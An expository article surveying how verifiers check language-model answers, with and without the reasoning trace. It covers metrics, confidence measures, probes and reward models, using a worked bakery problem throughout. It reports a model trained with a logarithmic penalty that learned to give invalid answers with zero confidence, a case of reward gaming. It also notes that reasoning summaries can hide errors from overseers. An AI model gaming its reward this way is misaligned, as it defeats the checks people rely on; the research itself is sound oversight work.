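# Checking a language model's answers with and without reading its reasoning

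## What a verifier is shown and how its success is measured

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so developers and users often use a second system, called a verifier, to check the answers. A verifier is any system that takes a question and a proposed answer and outputs a verdict or score on whether the answer is correct. The model that produced the answer is called the generator. A verifier can pick the best of many sampled answers, withhold a doubtful one from the user, or supply the reward signal for training another model.

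Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. A verifier could read this trace, but that takes extra computation because traces can be very long. The trace is also not always available. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, that providers may release the trace, a summary of it or neither. So it matters how many more wrong answers a verifier catches by reading the trace than by using only the answer and some measure of the generator's confidence.

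### One problem at five levels of access

Take a word problem. A bakery bakes 15 trays of 12 rolls. It sells two thirds of the rolls in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? The right answer is 30. Suppose the generator writes this trace:

1. 15 trays of 12 rolls make 180 rolls.
2. The bakery sells two thirds in the morning, which leaves 120.
3. It sells half of those in the afternoon, which leaves 60.

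It answers 60 and states a confidence of 0.9, meaning it puts its chance of being right at 90%. Step 2 is wrong because 120 is the number of rolls sold and 60 is the number left. Step 3 follows correctly from the wrong figure.

| The verifier has | In this case | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The bakery problem | Guess how often models fail on such problems |
| and the answer | 60 | Solve the problem again and compare |
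| and the confidence | 0.9 | Lean towards accepting, wrongly here |
| and a summary of the reasoning | "Found the total, then took off the morning and afternoon sales" | Check whatever the summary happens to mention |
| and the full trace | The three steps | Check each step and find the slip |

The second and third rows cover answer-only verifiers, and the last row covers trace-reading verifiers. Confidence can also come from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples, but neither is sure to help in this case. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes agreement as a measure of an answer's stability, because a model that misreads a question tends to misread it the same way each time.

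The invented summary in the table describes the right method but leaves out the mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a provider's summary may also leave out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to assess confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Yu and colleagues work through one case, finding the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The generator answered 27, but the correct answer is 3. Its third step gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, and later products reused the error. A verifier can find that step if it sees the full trace, but not if it sees only the answer or a summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and the number 27. In all three cases, it can still redo the calculation from the question, get 3 and reject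 the answer. The trace therefore helps to locate the error, but only experiments can show whether it also helps to catch the wrong answer, because that depends on how well the verifier does without it.

Hiding the question from the verifier as well would make it harder to measure how much the reasoning helps. A trace often restates the question, so a reader who lacks the question learns much more from the trace than just the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which the extra value of summaries and traces changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether it could see the prompt.

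### Trained verifiers and prompted judges

Developers create trained verifiers by training a model on labeled solutions. An outcome reward model usually reads the whole solution, but its training labels mark only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step, and its training labels are usually for individual steps too. On the bakery trace, a good one would give step 1 a high score and step 2 a low one. A language-model judge is a general model with no special training for verification. Someone prompts it with the question, the answer and perhaps the trace, and asks for a verdict.

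*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) defines a verifier as a function V(x, r), where x is the problem and r is the generator's response, including its reasoning and final answer. V equals 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The paper studies generative verifiers, which write out their own reasoning before giving a verdict. This matters a good deal when the generator's reasoning is hidden, because the verifier can still solve the bakery problem from scratch. A verifier that must reply at once has little to go on beyond whether 60 looks right.

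### Three questions about one solution

A verifier can be asked whether the answer is right, whether the reasoning is sound, and where the first error is. For the bakery trace, the replies are no, no and step 2. These are separate findings, since a trace can easily reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues labelled separately whether a solution's final answer was right, whether its reasoning contained an error, and which step contained the first error. They had three frontier models write step-numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, which gave 237 traces. They defined the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error unless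 the attempt includes a false statement. Physicists labelled most of the traces, and a debate between language models labelled all of them. Where both had labelled a trace, they agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time and on whether the trace contained an error 79.3% of the time. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The labels for the first faulty step are therefore much less reliable than the labels for the final answer.

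The task itself causes some of that disagreement. Suppose step 2 of the bakery trace had read only "two thirds of 180 is 120", which is true. The first false statement would then be in step 3, which treats 120 as the number of rolls remaining, though a reader looking for the cause might still point to step 2. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a method around this gap between the step that introduces an error and the step where it shows. A verifier that checks each step only against earlier steps can accept the step that introduced the error and flag a later one that follows from it.

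*Verify to Amplify* (2026) formally defines the verifier's task as returning the number of the first faulty step, or infinity if every step is correct. A solution can receive infinity without reaching the right answer, because the definition doesn't require the steps to make progress on the problem. A list of true but irrelevant remarks would also receive infinity.

Crossing the first two questions gives four combinations:

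- **Right answer, sound reasoning.** The trace finds 60 rolls left at noon and 30 at closing.
- **Right answer, flawed reasoning.** The trace works out that the bakery sold 30 rolls in the afternoon and reports that as the number left. Half sold and half left happen to be the same number.
- **Wrong answer, flawed reasoning.** This is the original trace, with its answer of 60.
- **Wrong answer, sound reasoning.** The trace arrives at 30 and the generator then writes 60 in the answer box.

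Yeadon and colleagues counted 130, 24, 83 and 0 cases in these four classes, respectively. The last class is empty partly because they count a step that contradicts the trace's earlier reasoning as an error. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) call their dataset of cases in the second class Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning.

How often models reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning depends on the task. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but common when models had to choose the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right preference with a flawed critique at a rate of 26%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34% and a smaller specialised model at 44%. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since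 bad reasoning seldom produces the right number by chance, while a guess between two options is right half the time.

In the physics traces, 24 of the 154 right answers (about 16%) came with a reasoning error, but only two of the 24 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. In the other 22, the error was corrected or abandoned later in the trace, it affected only a side claim, or the final answer did not depend on the faulty number. A false sentence in a trace is therefore weaker evidence against the answer than it may seem.

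### Why plain accuracy misleads

The measures below concern the first question, whether the answer is right. Error recall is the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Balanced accuracy combines them:

balanced accuracy = (error recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Random guessing scores 0.5. Papers use different names for the same measure. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, count accepting a right answer as the positive result, so their "true negative rate" is error recall, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects.

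Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 94 right. Three invented verifiers check the answers.

| Verifier | Wrong answers flagged (of 6) | Right answers flagged (of 94) | Plain accuracy | Error recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 94% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 6 | 94 | 6% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Checks imperfectly | 4 | 14 | 84% | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

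The verifier that does nothing has the highest plain accuracy of the three. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the third verifier first, but it doesn't show that 14 of the 18 answers this verifier flags are right. When wrong answers are rare, even a decent verifier raises mostly false alarms.

A judge's plain accuracy can rise even as it catches fewer wrong answers. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested judges on 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The generator, a small model called Qwen3-8B, had answered 94.0% of them correctly. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, its verdicts matched the truth 75.2% of the time with the reasoning hidden and 94.6% with it visible. With the reasoning visible, however, the judge accepted 99% of all answers. The published percentages imply that it flagged 18 of the 30 wrong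 answers without the reasoning and only 4 with it. Balanced accuracy therefore fell from about 0.68 to 0.57 while plain accuracy rose by 19 points. Thirty wrong answers is a small sample, but the direction is clear, and Tu and colleagues caution that such an easy dataset can create an illusion of improvement.

Error recall alone can also mislead. In the physics study, where the task was to flag flawed reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the flawed traces, but it flagged 94.5% of all traces, and its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

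Balanced accuracy can also mislead if the labels record something other than what the checker tests for. Yeadon and colleagues consider a hypothetical checker that knows the right answers and flags a trace exactly when its conclusion is wrong. When scored on whether the reasoning is sound, it reaches 0.888 without reading any of the reasoning, and it misses all 24 flawed traces with right answers. By their counts, a perfect detector of false steps would reach about 0.92 when scored on whether answers are right, while rejecting those same 24 right answers.

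Many verifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an answer. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. With 6 wrong and 94 right answers, there are 564 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and AUROC is the share in which the wrong answer gets the more suspicious score. Random guessing again gives 0.5, and for a verifier that outputs only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

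AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Yu and colleagues stress. Halving all of a generator's stated confidences would turn 0.9 into 0.45 but leave its AUROC unchanged. A verifier can therefore rank answers well even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

### What a fair comparison needs

If a verifier shown the reasoning trace catches more wrong answers than one that isn't, the trace explains the gain only if nothing else differed. Both verifiers must check the same answers from the same runs. Comparing a generator that displays its reasoning with one that hides it doesn't meet this condition, because displaying its reasoning can change what a model does, including how often it declines to answer.

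Both arms of the comparison must also use the same verifier, with the same instructions and the same limit on its own reasoning. *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, has one judge that sees the trace and decides whether every factual claim has support, and another that does not see the trace and decides whether the answer is correct. A difference between their verdicts could come from the different questions as easily as from the trace. Neither arm should include a reference answer, because the verifier could then compare conclusions instead of checking the answer itself.

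The verifier should see the generator's confidence both with and without the reasoning trace, because the trace itself reveals confidence. A generator that writes "wait, let me check that again" four times gives evidence about whether its answer is correct, and a single number might convey the same information much more briefly. For a question q, answer a, confidence c and reasoning trace r, the quantity of interest is the verifier's score (balanced accuracy or AUROC) when it sees (q, a, c, r) minus its score when it sees (q, a, c).

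Question difficulty can also inflate a verifier's score. A verifier that can only tell hard questions from easy ones will beat chance on a set that mixes the two, whether or not it sees the trace. Zhou and colleagues largely guard against this by drawing eight responses to each problem, four right and four wrong where enough of each are available, so knowing that a problem is hard does little to help the verifier tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

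Tu and colleagues come close to the full design. Their judge J returns J(q, a) in one arm and J(q, a, r) in the other for the same answers, and the difference between the two verdicts is the effect of the reasoning. However, neither arm has a confidence score, and the judges had to give their verdicts immediately, without writing out their own reasoning. A judge that could work through the bakery problem would get 30 and reject 60 without seeing the trace, but one that has to reply immediately relies much more on the text it is shown.

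## Verifiers that use only the answer and its confidence

An answer-only verifier can use four common measures of the generator's confidence. They differ in what access to the generator they need and in how much they depend on the reasoning trace.

### Four measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Answer-token probability is the average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its final answer. If the generator in the bakery problem writes 60 as two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.96, the answer's score is 0.97. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this average. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) instead uses a geometric mean, which here is also about 0.97. Both methods need the token probabilities, which many providers don't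 release.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. According to Damani and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) prompted language models to reply "true" or "false" and used the probability of the reply as the confidence. If the model is asked whether 60 is correct and gives "true" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. This measure is often called P(True). *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a variant for unfinished traces, in which the model outputs A if it expects the reasoning so far to lead to a right answer and B if it doesn't.

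Stated confidence is simpler still, because the model writes down a number. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) have models choose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). This method works with any model that returns text.

Agreement requires several attempts at the same question. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, use a version called semantic entropy, which they take from Farquhar and colleagues (2024). They sample ten answers, have a second model group the ones that mean the same thing, and compute

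H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the samples in group k. Suppose ten attempts at the bakery problem give 30 six times, 60 three times and 120 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed.

H is a score for the question, so it is 0.90 whether the verifier is checking 30 or 60. To score a particular answer, the verifier can use that answer's share, which is 0.6 for 30 and 0.3 for 60. If nine attempts contained the same mistake and gave 60 while one gave 30, H would fall to 0.33 and the wrong answer would have a share of 0.9, so both scores would mislead the verifier.

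### Calibration is not the same as detection

Papers on confidence often report expected calibration error, which measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. The usual method sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages these gaps weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

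Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, using questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. This is about what you would expect from a model with the same accuracy that always states 100% confidence. Its calibration error would be the gap between 100% and 63%, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because every answer would get the same score.

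On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the same model had a calibration error of only 0.09. The error was low because the model got 90.8% of the questions right. Its confidence was still no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a verifier could use the confidence to catch wrong answers.

### How well stated confidence works on different tasks

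Yoon and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. The table gives the range for four of them, each with about 32 billion parameters: R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep.

| Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.76–0.80 |
| NonambigQA (factual questions with one clear reading) | 0.72–0.76 |
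| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.78–0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.65–0.68 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 0.63–0.68 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 0.54–0.59 |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. On SuperGPQA's non-mathematical questions, stated confidence is barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The multiple-choice format also gives models evidence of their mistakes, because a worked answer that isn't among the options is likely wrong. Yoon and colleagues found that models without long reasoning used this evidence. These models tended to state 95% confidence when their answer was listed and 85% when they had to pick the closest option.

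Calibration error for these four models was 0.03 to 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.20 to 0.29 on NonambigQA. The models got fewer questions right on NonambigQA but rarely lowered their confidence to match.

More recent models can also be badly overconfident. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten traces per question for 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. On EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B got 26.7% right. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.53 but an AUROC of 0.81, so a verifier could still use it with a high enough threshold. On NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the AUROC was 0.71 and the calibration error 0.44. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Ministral-3-8B got 6.1% right and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53. These are all fairly small open models, and a search found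 no comparable figures for closed frontier models.

### Training a model to state its chances honestly

A reward that depends only on the answer gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for inaccurate confidence, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

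R = z − (q − z)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. In the bakery problem, the wrong answer of 60 gets −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 with a confidence of 0.2. The right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.99.

It may seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. To see why it can't, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

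p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty lacks this second property. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the logarithmic penalty on a toy prediction task, and it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The same penalty did not cause this behavior on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

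On HotpotQA, RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69 and cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, compared with training that rewarded only correctness. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. For models trained on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67 and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding a short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.78.

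The gains carry over unevenly to other tasks. The model trained on HotpotQA reached an AUROC of 0.73 on TriviaQA, 0.72 on MATH-500 and 0.74 on GSM8K, but only 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains also depend on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR raised AUROC on HotpotQA only from 0.53 to 0.58, though the average on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

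A model trained with RLCR writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and then a confidence score. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model without calibration training only cut the error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the calibration reward. Even without the analysis, the model still has its full reasoning and answer in context when it writes the score.

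### Confidence after reasoning already depends on the trace

The same is true of answer-token probability. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* gives a formula in which the probability of each answer token depends on the question, the generated reasoning and any earlier answer tokens. In the earlier notation, the confidence c is a function of the question q and the trace r as well as the answer a. Hiding r from the verifier therefore doesn't remove everything r contributed.

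The trace may make answer-token probability misleading. Once the generator has written that 60 rolls are left, it will give the token 60 a high probability in the answer box, even though step 2 was wrong. Damani and colleagues say answer-token probability is so overconfident because the model has usually committed to its answer during the reasoning. On GSM8K, answer-token probability had an AUROC of 0.78 for the model trained on HotpotQA but 0.48 for the one trained on mathematics. Perhaps the second model had committed more firmly to its answers by the time it wrote them out, but the experiment doesn't test that.

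Podolak and Verma varied the length of the reasoning trace to find out how much it contributes to stated confidence. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions from five factual and mathematical datasets and stopped its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. If the model tried to finish early, they appended "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.72 with about 220 tokens, and it reached 0.88 with the longest budgets.

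More reasoning also changes the answers, so some of this gain could come from having different errors to detect. This is much less of a concern for the factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed (51% without reasoning and 53% with about 220 tokens). The result for the mathematical questions is harder to interpret, because AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.73 but accuracy also rose from 27% to 56%.

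Yoon and colleagues cut traces at every tenth of their length and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used factual questions for the same reason. Calibration improved steadily over the trace for nearly all the reasoning models, but models without long reasoning showed no consistent improvement. On TriviaQA, removing the trace from R1-Distill-Qwen lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.69 and raised calibration error from 0.04 to 0.15. On NonambigQA, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.62 and calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.36. The model answered again without the trace, which lowered its accuracy by about three points on each dataset, so the two conditions don't score exactly the same answers.

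Cutting the detours and changes of mind from the trace, so that only the steps supporting the final answer remained, lowered AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.73. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised AUROC to 0.84 but worsened calibration error to 0.11, because the model now gave a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the 95% answers were mostly right. The model's confidence can evidently separate its better answers from its worse ones without hedging words in the trace.

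Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no reliable confidence to report until it has explored possible answers in writing. That seems too strong, since stated confidence did better than chance on factual questions in both studies even without a trace. Agreement among ten samples also worked well without any reasoning. It had an AUROC of 0.88 over all the questions and used about 218 tokens per question. A measure of confidence can therefore be useful without a trace, although only 37% of the answers in that test were right. It is unclear whether agreement would work as well on the harder-to-spot errors that remain after reasoning.

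### Using the trace without following its argument

Some verifiers process the trace but never judge whether a step follows from the one before. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compute the probability the generator assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question after each step of the trace. When they ran Llama-3.1-70B on 50 algebra problems, wrong traces usually converged on their answer early, in one case after 20% to 40% of the steps, while right traces converged in the last fifth. A small verifier trained on these probabilities improved accuracy for most of the models, datasets and reasoning methods they tested. The verifier needs access to the generator's probabilities and a fixed list of options.

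Averaging the generator's confidence over the tokens of a trace may be less informative. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plots the output of DeepConf, which uses this kind of average, for 32 traces on each of three problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The average curves for right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. The curves from earlier process reward models, which do read the steps, overlapped too. Three problems are too few to conclude much about either method.

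Another approach is to measure how well the trace fits the answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reasoning from the question and the answer. To check an answer, the second model computes the average log-probability of the generator's trace, and a low value counts against the answer. This check needs no reference answer and only one pass over the text. On the bakery trace, the result would depend on whether the trained model assigns a low probability to the slip in step 2, given an answer of 60.

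Activation probes avoid the text entirely. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts from this list whether an answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built theirs as follows:

1. They split each trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new line of reasoning, and merged the pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer.
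2. Another language model extracted that answer and labelled it right or wrong.
3. They took the generator's hidden state at the last token of the piece.
4. They trained a classifier with at most one hidden layer to predict the label. Often a linear classifier, which just takes a weighted sum, was enough.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the MATH competition problems, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Their calibration error was 0.10 or lower on all four. The probes mainly judged intermediate answers, so these figures don't directly apply to final answers.

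The probes worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. One trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME itself, but its calibration error was 0.28. One trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden states before the generator had written the intermediate answer. The probes' accuracy halfway through a piece was only 10 points below its peak of 79%, so they could partly predict the trace's eventual success or failure well before any answer appeared.

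Xi and colleagues compared a probe with stated confidence on the same traces. The probe reads the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and was trained only on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for stated confidence, and a calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.529. On NQ-open, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.71. Stated confidence therefore misses much of the information in the hidden state about whether the answer is correct, and a trace-reading verifier that beats stated confidence may not beat a better measure of confidence.

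Much of the probe's success comes from identifying which questions the generator tends to answer correctly. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. In one example, the generator named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85%. The probe gave the answer 66.5%, which would still pass many thresholds.

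Because users of a text-only service can't see hidden states, Xi and colleagues also trained a model to state the probe's score as its own confidence. This cut Qwen3-14B's average calibration error on the three datasets outside the training data from 0.54 to 0.11.

The best place in the trace to apply a probe is not settled. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues found that using only the last token gave nearly random results, while taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.95. The last-token result seems to conflict with the good results from single positions above, but these probes predict a model's later behaviour on safety tasks as well as mathematics, so the results aren't directly comparable.

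### Reading the trace compared with using the confidence

Damani and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on the same answers. They measured answer-token probability and also trained 7-billion-parameter classifiers to read the question and the whole solution and predict whether the answer was right. The answers came from the two models trained without a calibration reward, one on HotpotQA and the other on mathematics, and each model had its own classifier.

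| Generator trained on | Test questions | AUROC, classifier reading the solution | AUROC, answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA, some evidence removed | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | GPQA | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.78 |
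| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics | HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | GPQA | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Reading the solution helps most when the classifier is both trained and tested on mathematics, where it outperforms answer-token probability by 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier trained on HotpotQA does worse than answer-token probability on both mathematical datasets, by 0.21 on GSM8K. On science questions, neither method is much better than chance. Several of the smaller gaps, including the one on ordinary HotpotQA, are within the margins of error.

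These gaps don't measure the value of the trace alone. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, which answer-token probability doesn't use. It also read the question, so it could learn which kinds of question the generator gets wrong. In the version of HotpotQA with evidence removed, a third of the questions have no relevant paragraph, and a classifier could detect that without reading the reasoning. A classifier trained on only the question and the answer would have separated the trace's effect from these others, but the study doesn't include one.

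*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a smaller difference between its two conditions. Its method measures how unlikely the generator's text is under a second model, with no training on right and wrong answers. Over eight pairs of models on GSM8K, the average AUROC was 0.663 when the second model scored the full trace and 0.618 when it scored only the final answer. The much longer trace thus added a modest 0.045. When the same models were given the question and the proposed answer and asked directly whether the answer was correct, their P(True) scores had an average AUROC of only 0.463, slightly worse than chance.

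Podolak and Verma compared DeepSeek's stated confidence with a score from a second model that read its reasoning. They gave GPT-4o-mini only the reasoning, had it predict DeepSeek's final answer, and treated a wide spread of predictions as a sign of uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, no better than the 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful, and a verifier that used both might do better than either. GPT-4o-mini was only predicting DeepSeek's answer, so a verifier that checked the steps for mistakes might also find errors that both scores missed.

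The verifier's strength may also matter. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on HotpotQA solutions, some with a written analysis of uncertainty and some without. The analysis helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference to the one with 7 billion, which could apparently infer the uncertainty from the solution itself. The solutions with an analysis came from a different generator than those without, but the two generators had similar accuracy.

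None of these studies tests a verifier with and without the reasoning trace while giving it the confidence both times. For code, a search found no test that compares reading the solution with using confidence on the same answers.

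## Trained verifiers that read the solution

The classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained to judge whole solutions are outcome reward models. Work on such verifiers goes back to 2021 and is mostly about mathematics. Much of it compares outcome reward models with process reward models. Both kinds of model read the reasoning, so these comparisons don't show whether reading it helps.

### The labels differ, but the input is the same

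To train an outcome reward model, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the training data as triples of a problem, a sampled solution and a label marking the solution correct or incorrect. A language model then learns to predict the label from the problem and solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, labeled each solution by checking only its final answer. A program can do this, so labeling takes little human effort.

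Process reward models need a label for each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the generator's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Every earlier step got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first negative one.

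The bakery trace that ends in 60 gets a single outcome label, "wrong". Uesato and colleagues' method would label its steps correct, incorrect, incorrect. The step labels show where the mistake is, whereas a model trained only on outcome labels has to infer that from thousands of other examples.

The "outcome" in "outcome reward model" refers to the training labels, not the input. When a process reward model does better, the gain comes from more informative labels, so it doesn't measure how much worse either model would do if it saw only the answer.

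### From step scores to one score

An outcome reward model usually gives one score for the whole solution, its prediction at the last token. A process reward model scores each step, and the right rule for combining those scores depends on what they mean.

Suppose the bakery trace has four steps, and a process reward model gives them the invented scores below. The middle column is the probability that a step is right if all the earlier steps are right. The last column is the probability that all the steps so far are right, which is the running product of the middle column.

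| Step | This step is right | All steps so far are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 15 trays of 12 rolls make 180 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. Selling two thirds in the morning leaves 120 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 3. The bakery sells half of 120, which is 60 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 4. 120 − 60 leaves 60 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Four common rules then give these scores for the solution:

| Rule | Using "this step is right" | Using "all steps so far are right" |
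|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The last-step rule works badly with the first kind of score. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, so the solution gets 0.95 and passes despite the earlier mistake. With the second kind, the last step's score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same mistake three times. Uesato and colleagues trained their model on labels of the second kind.

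Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores. When neutral steps counted as positive, their best verifier picked a right solution for 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. Choosing the product or the minimum made little difference in these tests, although the product penalizes long solutions. Four steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.89, while twenty such steps have a product of 0.54.

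Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built the product into the training itself. Their model outputs h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that the earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution with T steps is right is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

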